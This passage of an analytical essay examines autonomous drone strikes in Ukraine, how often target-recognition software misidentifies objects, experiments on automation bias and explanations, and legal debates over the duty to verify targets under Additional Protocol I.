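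Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that all systems then deployed on the battlefield still had a human in the loop "to a significant degree". Some operations had used slightly more autonomy. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in lorries near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. It said that drones that lost their signal had used AI to follow a planned route, and that their warheads had armed automatically on detecting a target. Parked military aircraft on an air base are close to ideal targets for such a weapon, because they are military by nature and few civilian objects nearby look like them.

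### Drones that choose their own targets

Two cases from Ukraine appear to go beyond target lock. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays an interview that drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave New Scientist. He said that in 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, set to attack whatever they recognised. The quadcopters had no link to a pilot and sent back no video. Crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

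The account rests on the word of a supplier speaking two years after the event, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. If it is accurate, Kokhanovskyy described the activation conditions quite clearly when he said "everything it sees will be killed". With a target profile that broad, the choice of area was almost the only protection for anyone who was not a lawful target, including soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people by its drones, though officials were discussing looser rules with manufacturers.

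In the other case, a small Russian drone, a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, writes that Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone did not reach the station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded beside people sheltering below.

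The evidence for autonomy is much better than in Libya. According to the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for a pilot's signals, and the group of about six that attacked that day transmitted nothing. They carried small Nvidia computers with unencrypted contents, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. The code is stronger evidence than the missing antennas. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* rightly notes that missing antennas alone would prove little, since a drone can also fly a fixed route to fixed coordinates.

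Some doubt remains because the wreckage the reporters saw came from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the one that killed the three people. All the investigators were Ukrainian. A list of object types shows what the software could attack, but not what it had selected when the drone hit the wall.

Even on the officials' account, this was not a false positive, because the drone flew into the apartment building without the software misidentifying the building as a propane tank. If the drone had flown on and hit a tank, it would have done what its users intended, but the target would still have been part of an ordinary petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. A false-positive rate measures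 how often a weapon departs from its user's intention, so a low rate does not protect civilian objects that the user intends to hit.

No public report seems to document a strike in which image recognition clearly mistook a civilian object for a military one. This is weak evidence that such errors don't happen, because these weapons are still uncommon and an error would be hard to find. Activists quoted in an Associated Press story carried by WFTV (2026) say that armed drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts but are not yet in wide use. A drone with no radio link can't be jammed, but it also can't send pictures back, and it usually destroys its own computer when it strikes. Its users may never find out what it hit, so they can learn little about the false-positive rate from combat use.

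More such weapons are probably coming. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators have found the same Nvidia module in four families of Russian weapons, and that versions of it start at $249. Ukraine has tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. One expert interviewed by UNN warned that on long flights without contact, an error on a 200-kilometre route could make a drone a danger to civilians or its own side. A 1 per cent error over that distance would put the drone two kilometres from where its users meant it to search. Users who had carefully checked the intended area for civilian traffic might know nothing about a village where the drone starts searching instead.

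### Better tests, warnings and abstention

Wider testing is the most useful of the proposed measures, because all the others depend on it. Ukraine now lets more than 100 companies use combat footage to train software for hunting enemy drones. Such footage shows the dirt, damage and bad light that staged images lack. A useful collection for weapons that attack vehicles would also need footage of many local civilian vehicles, which armies have less reason to film.

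Engineers can also add a check for images that differ too much from the training data. If the weapon was trained only on summer images and the camera records snow, the check could warn an operator or stop the attack. The check has a threshold and makes errors of its own, and it will miss a civilian lorry that resembles the training images but that the classifier scores highly as a target. A simpler safeguard may be more useful. The makers could state the seasons, light, altitudes and camera angles in which they tested the weapon, and add software that blocks any search outside those conditions. The operator would then receive the warning before launch, while there is still time to choose another weapon.

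Abstention means that the weapon holds fire when the score falls in a doubtful range. In the busy area described in the first section, the loose threshold matched all 20 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, and the strict threshold matched 16 and 10. If the weapon attacks only above the strict threshold and refers everything between the two to a person, that person receives 94 images, 4 of which show military vehicles. A careful operator could identify those four without approving an attack on any of the others. But the operator must reject almost every image, often within seconds, and may start to skip through them when tired. The weapon would also attack the 10 civilian vehicles above the strict threshold without referring them to the operator.

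A drone without a link cannot refer uncertain identifications to an operator, so abstention works as a stricter threshold, with the same loss of four targets. Its users also need to know whether it lands, disarms itself or explodes when its battery runs out.

### Keeping the profile fixed

A network can keep adjusting itself during use. Moyes thinks that states could prohibit this in weapons, and the case for doing so is strong. A commander judges an attack before switching the weapon on, so if its target profile then changes, the commander has judged a different weapon from the one that strikes. Moyes also foresees a legal loophole. States generally accept that they must review a weapon again after a significant change, but an army could argue that a weapon approved as self-adjusting has not changed when its profile does, and so needs no new review.

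He would allow new profiles between missions, provided that reviewers have approved them for that weapon and the commander understands them. Judging by the rule of three, this condition is demanding, because the 300 clean trials count only for the version tested. After retraining, the weapon may match some objects that it did not match before, so strictly speaking the count restarts from zero. An army that updates its drones every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage will struggle to run 3,000 new trials each time. It could test each update overnight on a large set of recorded images, which would catch many new errors as long as the engineers never train on those images.

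A fixed profile also does not protect against changes in the weapon's surroundings. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up coverings around likely targets to confuse image recognition. Such measures make old test results less reliable even though the software has not changed, and they may shift attacks onto something else nearby.

### Profiles of protected objects

The most disputed measure is a second profile, for things that should block a strike, such as an ambulance or a school bus. Moyes objects, as the first section noted, that such a profile protects only what it lists. A farmer on a tractor is fully protected by law but probably absent from the list. Moyes's deeper worry is that the profile shifts the burden onto civilians to identify themselves. He also worries that if soldiers know the red cross and red crescent automatically stop certain weapons, the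 emblems' special status may be at risk.

Maya Brehm extends the point in a 2019 policy note for Article 36. She warns that when users clear an area to make an autonomous weapon safe, people who remain inside may have to show that they are not targets, even though the burden of proof should be on the user. Her criticism applies even to fences and evacuations, which are among the most effective protections in practice. Fences do make people outside them safer, but her criticism means that an army may not treat someone's presence inside as evidence that they are an enemy.

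There is still a real case for blocking profiles. Kramer reports that some experts would eventually require weapons to carry AI, because a bomb or shell falls without any check on what it is about to hit. The argument is most convincing when a person has already chosen the target. If a guided bomb is heading for an ammunition store and a bus pulls up outside, software that recognises the bus and steers the bomb into an empty field can only reduce the harm. The software does not decide who is an enemy, and if it fails to recognise the bus, the result is the same as without it.

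For a weapon that also selects its own targets, the benefit of a blocking profile depends on how its users respond. Suppose that 10 of the 40 vehicles wrongly matched at the setting that misidentifies 40 of 2,000 civilian vehicles are buses and ambulances, and that the blocking profile recognises 8 of them. Wrong strikes then fall by a fifth, from 40 to 32. If commanders feel reassured and use the weapon where there are 2,500 civilian vehicles of the same mix, the number returns to 40. Commanders could easily accept this 25% increase in traffic without noticing. The blocking profile does not protect the other kinds of vehicle that are wrongly matched. Only a better target profile or a quieter area would protect them.

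## Experiments on training, explanations and trust in automated identification

Researchers have tested whether people can learn to recognise when a machine's identification is likely to be wrong, mostly by giving them automated advice they can accept or reject. Accepting wrong advice resembles approving a strike on a false positive, or failing to cancel one. The results are also relevant to the decision to switch a weapon on, but not to what happens afterwards if nobody reviews its strikes.

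### Errors with and without an automated aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same monitoring task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but that the map and gauges were always right.

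The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The table uses the experiment's average scores from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*. The last figure for wrong instructions is the unaided group's total minus its other scores.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
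| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of its wrong instructions, and together they followed 65 per cent of them, although a glance at the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong.

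The aid still improved the total score. It added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and subtracted about 0.51 for each one it got wrong, so at those rates it would stop improving the score once it mishandled about a fifth of events. The rates would probably change as people noticed more failures. The calculation also weights all errors equally, but a commander may consider a strike on a bus much worse than a missed tank.

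The students checked too little even though they underrated the aid. On average they thought that 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so telling them the true figure would have raised their trust. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

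### Warnings, orders to check and a second person

Skitka's team then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The team told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told a second group that they must check them. It told a third group that they must check too, and also explained how people come to rely too much on such aids and the two kinds of error that result. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

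Only the explanation clearly helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. That was a third fewer than in the first group, but still more than 40% of the wrong instructions. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that participants missed when the aid was silent.

The order to check, the word "Verify" and the second person made no measurable difference. The second person had arithmetic problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. But a real crew member usually has other work too, as the captain's adviser on the Vincennes did. The experiment took place straight after the training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasted. Rules such as the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems can require training, but training that mainly tells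 operators to verify may achieve little.

Another of Skitka's experiments helps explain why. Seventy students read about an aircraft emergency in which the computer blamed one engine and the gauges blamed the other. The researchers asked them 18 times which engine to shut down, varying the stated reliability of the two sources. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not look at the other evidence, rather than because they looked at it and dismissed it.

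If that is right, it supports display changes like the one Fogarty proposed for Aegis, which put contrary evidence where people will see it without searching. But the students in this experiment had no joystick to manage and no deadline, so a busy operator might still overlook that evidence.

### Does general knowledge of AI help?

Teaching operators about AI in general would be easier than teaching them the weaknesses of each weapon. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the effect of general knowledge about AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants judged whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

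In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether it was right. They also scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience.

People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

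The curve is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. Only 25 people were at the top of the knowledge scale, having answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Participants also had different backgrounds, so something other than their knowledge of AI, such as their general education, may explain part of the difference.

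A result about the quality of the changes is more persuasive. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with little background in AI were about as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse, while nearly 70 per cent of such changes by those with the most background were improvements.

Even so, the experiment measured knowledge of AI in general, and the participants knew almost nothing about this adviser. An operator may understand how neural networks learn without knowing that one drone's software mistakes milk tankers for fuel lorries. The vague claim that the adviser had been extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by less than two percentage points.

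### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

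When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

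These findings are encouraging for armed forces, but they do not show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, so cadets were not randomly assigned to training. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, when most people had less experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's teaching on AI and on decisions in war may have helped. Yet neither AI background nor practice score predicted errors once the analysis separated cadets from civilians, so the lessons on AI are a less likely explanation.

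They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that the cadets' caution had a downside. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The number of trials used to calculate it is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions, compared with 18 per cent for the young civilians here. One likely reason is that people in the aircraft task had to identify the target themselves before they saw any advice. In the flight simulator, the aid often gave its advice first, and the students were also busy with a joystick. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but an army could easily test the idea by hiding the machine's label until the operator has looked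 at the raw image and made a choice. Operators would have the extra seconds for this when the target is a parked lorry, but perhaps not when it is an incoming missile.

### Displays that explain the machine's reasoning

A display can also explain each recommendation as it appears. Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software adviser recommended a first and a second plan. Each participant used three versions of the display, which showed progressively more about the adviser, including its reasoning and uncertainty. In three of the eight missions with each version, the adviser was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes.

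As the display revealed more, participants performed better and trusted the adviser more, without taking longer or finding the work harder. This is useful for the military because many weapon crews could not use an explanation that takes a minute to read.

Later work found that more detail in explanations can also do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked people to supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software adviser suggested route changes. Showing the adviser's reasoning made people less likely to accept its suggestions without thinking. Adding further, ambiguous details made them complacent again and worsened their performance. In a second experiment, where participants had more information about the suggested route from the start, the explanations made little difference.

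*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five such studies, including Mercado's, for Australia's defence research agency. Explaining the reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies further information reduced it. Findings about showing uncertainty conflicted. Mercado's participants trusted the adviser more when it showed its uncertainty, but participants in another study found the display less usable when it included uncertainty.

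*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger reason for caution. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was 84 per cent accurate on the reviews and 65 per cent accurate on the logic questions, about the same as people working alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

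On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the standard explanation was added. The explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, explanations helped people reject wrong answers, possibly because most people could easily see those mistakes.

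Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for the second most likely answer whenever the AI had low confidence. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but did not make significantly better decisions overall. An operator can know that a label is doubtful without knowing what the object is.

They point out that earlier studies had biased their results in favour of explanations by using an AI far more accurate than its users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51 per cent, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their average score. But an operator who supervises a weapon must catch its errors, and a persuasive explanation makes that harder.

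Mercado's and Bansal's results may differ because the explanations let people compare different things. Mercado's participants had information that the adviser had failed to take into account, so seeing its reasoning could reveal the omission. In Bansal's tasks, the highlighted words came from the same review that the AI had misread. A weapon display that highlights a hot engine to explain the label "tank" would be just as convincing if the vehicle were a bus. If the display also noted that the software had measured heat but had not checked the vehicle's shape, the operator would know to look at the shape.

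Confidence scores did as well as explanations in these experiments, but the conditions were favourable. For the reviews, Bansal's team calibrated the AI's scores on examples from the same collection. A weapon may encounter a very different mix of objects from the one used to calibrate it.

### Practice with failures and tests of prediction

Trainers could plant known failures among a system's correct identifications and tell trainees afterwards which ones they missed. Otherwise, trainees may never see a failure. If a system is wrong on average once in 100 identifications, a trainee who practises on 100 has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

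The support for this measure is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-relied on an aid more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Bansal's participants, who learned after each answer whether they had been right, also said they ignored the AI most often on the book reviews, where its mistakes were easiest to see. But exposure to failures is not enough, since Skitka's students encountered twelve failures and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Trainers would also have to tell crews the real error rate. Otherwise, crews who had practised with many planted failures might reject correct warnings in combat.

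Showing operators a weapon's false positives as well as its successes would help the commander who does not know that civilian engines match the target profile. None of the experiments above compares operators who have seen such examples with operators who have not. They suggest that general warnings are weak, because Skitka's students knew the aid was fallible but rarely acted on that knowledge. A photograph of a vehicle that the software mistakes for a target is easier to act on than a general warning, although it may not prepare operators for other errors.

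The third proposal is to test whether operators can predict what the weapon will strike. Bansal and colleagues warn that testing whether people can guess an AI's answer can be a misleading substitute for measuring the decisions they make with its help. This warning applies less to a weapon whose strikes nobody reviews, because predicting what it will match is a large part of the decision to switch it on. The pilots who shut down an engine would have passed a written exam on fire warnings, so the test for a supervisor should also include stopping a wrong strike under time pressure.

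Trainers also need to score predictions of strikes on civilian vehicles separately. Suppose they show a trainee 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles, of which the weapon would strike 19 and 4 respectively. A trainee who knows only that the weapon "targets military vehicles" will predict strikes on all 20 military vehicles and no civilian ones. That gives 35 correct answers out of 40, or 88 per cent, which sounds like a pass, but the trainee has missed all four strikes on civilian vehicles.

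Armies could compare these methods by assigning crews to them at random. If crews with ordinary training followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, as the cadets did, researchers would need about 530 decisions involving wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a method that halved the rate. If researchers deliberately gave each person wrong advice six times, they would need roughly 90 people in each group, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

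## The duty under the law of war to verify targets

The law of war sets a minimum for what operators and commanders must try to find out before they attack, regardless of their training. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty does not mention autonomous weapons, and lawyers disagree about how much a user must establish before switching one on.

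### What the rules require

| Subject | Rule in plain words | Article | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military objective | An object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time | 52(2) | 8 |
| Doubt | If in doubt, attackers must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian | 52(3) | Less clear |
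| Indiscriminate attacks | Attackers must aim at a specific military objective, with a weapon that they can aim at one and whose effects they can limit | 51(4) | 11–13 |
| Proportionality | Attackers must not attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | 51(5)(b) | 14 |
| Verification | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
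| Choice of weapon | They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Calling off | Once it is clear that the target is not a military objective, they must stop the attack or put it on hold | 57(2)(b) | 19 |

The last column lists the matching rules in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the body of practice that states accept as binding. Customary law also binds countries that have not joined the Protocol, including the United States, Israel and Iran. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pairs the bans and precautions with the same customary rules. The presumption in cases of doubt is less firmly established outside the treaty. The ICRC attributes it to the Protocol and describes the wider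 duty more loosely, as a duty to assess whether there are enough signs to justify an attack.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. When diplomats negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that the duty to verify could realistically fall only on senior officers. Sari finds that most states now read the duty more broadly. The British military manual applies it to anyone with some discretion over the attack, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. An operator who chooses an autonomous weapon's area or mode would therefore share the duty with the commander.

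### When the attack begins

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. It does not settle when an attack by an autonomous weapon starts. The attack could start when a person switches the weapon on, or hours later when a vehicle triggers it.

In its position paper, published in October 2025 and updated in 2026, the ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack that begins when the user switches the weapon on. It reasons that only humans may make the legal judgements and that no human helps choose targets after that moment, so the judgements must come first. It also cites the rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. The ICRC therefore wants users to judge in advance every strike that anything in the area could trigger while the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably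 foresee, which would include market-day traffic.

The ICRC paper describes a case close to that of Moyes's commander, who uses an engine-heat weapon against tanks without knowing that civilian engines can also trigger it. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to switch on a weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and if so what, and compares this to firing blind. The commander would therefore have broken the law even if every strike had happened to destroy a tank.

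The ICRC's test concerns what could trigger the weapon in the circumstances of use. A commander who had checked that a stretch of desert held only enemy tanks could pass it while knowing little about the target profile, but one who had not thought about civilian traffic could not. Knowing that civilian vehicles match the profile is not enough either, because the ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to switch on a weapon against troop carriers where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

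Users must also understand how the sensors work and how darkness, weather or enemy deception affects them. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs. Someone who drops one needs to know whether it follows a laser or a satellite signal, because smoke can block the laser and false signals can mislead a satellite receiver. Commanders would need to know more under this standard than under Moyes's, since he would tell them only the practical consequences of the profile. In most cases, a good list of those consequences would give commanders the same information, as long as it included how the consequences change at night or in the rain.

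### Why the ICRC prefers objects that are military by nature

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. In its example, this would exclude a civilian vehicle that an army briefly requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while it is doing that job.

Suppose a bus carries troops for two hours. A commander switches on a weapon that recognises this bus perfectly and leaves it on for six hours, including those two. If the weapon is equally likely to find the bus at any time in that period, there is a two-in-three chance that it will strike when the bus is a civilian object. A better sensor would not help, because the bus looks the same throughout. A tank remains a military objective in nearly all circumstances, so a commander's judgement that it is one is much more likely to still be correct six hours later.

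The ICRC adds that objects of this kind are easier to tell from civilian ones. In its example, a weapon is unlikely to confuse an enemy submarine with a merchant ship, but a utility truck that soldiers have taken over may look just like the trucks in which civilians are fleeing. This second advantage depends on the target profile. Tanks look distinctive, but the engine-heat weapon does not detect their appearance, so its commander could obey the restriction fully and still hit buses. Likewise, the Patriot batteries in 2003 were meant to target only missiles but shot down friendly aircraft.

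### Sari's objection

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that nobody can finish verifying a target when switching on an autonomous weapon. He divides the duty into four tasks:

1. Gather information about the possible target and the situation.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
3. Decide whether an object of that kind is a lawful target.
4. Confirm that the object about to be struck is the one that the information and the legal decision were about.

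An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty to verify applies to that particular object, which the weapon has not yet found when the user switches it on. The user can complete the third task for a whole category in advance, but the weapon has to do the fourth and parts of the first two.

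How much this matters depends on the weapon. The Harpy recognises hostile radars by their transmissions, which also define that category of target, so Sari thinks it contributes only modestly to verification. He contrasts it with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by machine learning. This weapon searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and divides its attack among them. It uses learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correlate. By that measure, the engine-heat weapon is very unreliable, because a hot engine is a poor proxy for "enemy armoured vehicle".

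Sari's main argument against the ICRC is that if only humans may make the legal judgements, and one of them is impossible before the weapon finds its target, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Neither the ICRC nor most states believe that. Sari concludes that the law allows machines to perform parts of the duty if they can meet the standard it sets for people.

The ICRC has a reasonable reply for some cases. If a user has established that everything in an area that could match is a military objective, it makes no legal difference which one the weapon strikes, because the user has already judged them all. The reply fails once civilian objects that might match are in the area, because the lawfulness of the strike then depends on the weapon's ability to distinguish them from military objectives. The ICRC would forbid that use, while Sari would permit it if the weapon were good enough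 at making the distinction.

Part of the dispute comes from the words "specific military objective" in the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts think a class of targets can be specific enough, while others say that for autonomous weapons the objective must be one particular target.

According to Sari, users must choose the target category, set the level of certainty required for a match and give the weapon only tasks it can perform. Moyes's commander, who does not know that civilian engines match, has not assessed how reliable a match is. If it was feasible to find out, the commander has still failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

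Sari also holds that the duty continues after the weapon is activated. He sees three ways for users to meet it: the weapon can send its data back to a person, which is slow; make the remaining judgements itself, which current technology cannot do for proportionality; or hold fire whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful. Holding fire would not save the bus in Moyes's case either, because a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank would not detect a risk to civilians.

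### How much doubt the law allows

An early draft of the Protocol included wording that attackers "shall ensure" they had identified a military objective. Britain objected that this would impose an unrealistic, absolute duty, and the conference settled on "everything feasible". The duty is therefore one of effort, so an attacker can fulfil it and still misidentify a target. Sari's survey shows that states disagree about how much doubt may remain.

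| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt means seeking more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not a lawful target |
| United Kingdom | Civilian status prevails only if doubt is substantial |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

Sari thinks the search for one fixed level is mistaken, because the right level depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification.

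Only Norway's standard converts directly into a number, and it is surprisingly permissive. In an area with 20 military vehicles, the weapon in the first section would meet Norway's standard until the number of civilian vehicles reached 950. If "reasonable certainty" meant 95 per cent, a figure that neither France nor Spain gives, the limit would fall to 50 civilian vehicles. A commander cannot tell whether the weapon meets the legal standard without counting the traffic.

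Sari argues that a weapon respects the presumption that doubtful objects are civilian if it holds fire when its confidence falls below a set level. This safeguard works only if someone adjusts the level to the place where the army will use the weapon. In a busy area, a confidence score of 0.95 can correspond to a 16 per cent chance that the object is a tank, as calculated in the section on loitering munitions.

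### Heller's case against human control

Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, disputes the idea that autonomous weapons will always break the law because they lack human understanding. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that attackers usually need to recognise objects and outward behaviour, such as a uniform or raised hands, and seldom need to read intentions. He concedes that a person would be better at understanding that children with realistic toy guns are playing. He also accepts that machines will struggle to judge military advantage, but doubts that exhausted and frightened soldiers judge it any better.

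His evidence about recognition is weaker than his argument about law. He cites software that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, but that result is of little use in estimating how often a weapon would mistake a civilian lorry for a tank.

Heller wants certification before an attack instead of human control during it, an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. People would choose a lawful target or class of targets, then establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would do this away from the fighting, with time to think. The proposal fits the experience of the Patriot crews, who had a minute or less to decide. It also depends almost entirely on what the certifiers know. Nobody could honestly certify the engine-heat weapon for a road with civilian traffic without asking what else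 has a hot engine, so a commander cannot use Heller's scepticism about human control to excuse ignorance.

Heller and the ICRC draw opposite lessons from the duty of precaution. Heller argues that if an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than soldiers would, an army able to use it must do so. The ICRC argues that if another weapon would let a person step in and prevent harm, the army may have to choose that one. Either argument can be right in a given battle, depending on measured error rates, which armies rarely publish.

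### Can a commander accept some wrong strikes?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, defends a more tolerant reading. It gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may also strike some of the heavy construction vehicles in the area. The article argues that the attack is not automatically unlawful, because destroying the tanks may be critical, no more discriminating weapon may be available, and the risk to civilians may not outweigh the advantage.

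That argument holds only if the commander knows about the construction vehicles. According to the article, a reliable weapon's errors will be fairly predictable, but only someone who knows what matches the weapon's activation conditions can predict them. A commander who doesn't know that civilian vehicles match cannot weigh the risk to those vehicles or look for a more discriminating weapon.

Proportionality also seems doubtful as a test for mistaken strikes because, as Sari points out, the rule applies only to attacks directed at military objectives. Suppose the weapon hits 19 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, as in the quieter area in the first section. The tolerant reading would let the commander weigh the 4 vehicles against the 19 tanks. Sari's point suggests instead that a strike aimed at a civilian lorry is a failure of verification, which tanks hit in other strikes cannot justify. The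 ICRC would let a commander consider several strikes together only if they formed a single operation, for example against the radars of one air-defence system, and even then each strike would need a lawful target. The stricter reading seems closer to the treaty, but it cannot mean that any risk of error makes an attack unlawful, because "everything feasible" would then be as absolute as the wording the drafters rejected.

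The article also relies on the Rendulic rule, under which a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule is named after a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway in 1944, because he had honestly believed it was militarily necessary. The rule protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but information can be reasonably available to someone who never asks for it. If the weapon's instructions listed civilian vehicles that match, failing to read the list would not be a defense for Moyes's commander. If nobody had tested civilian vehicles, the commander could still have found out by asking that the tests had not been done.

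### Mistakes, negligence and recklessness

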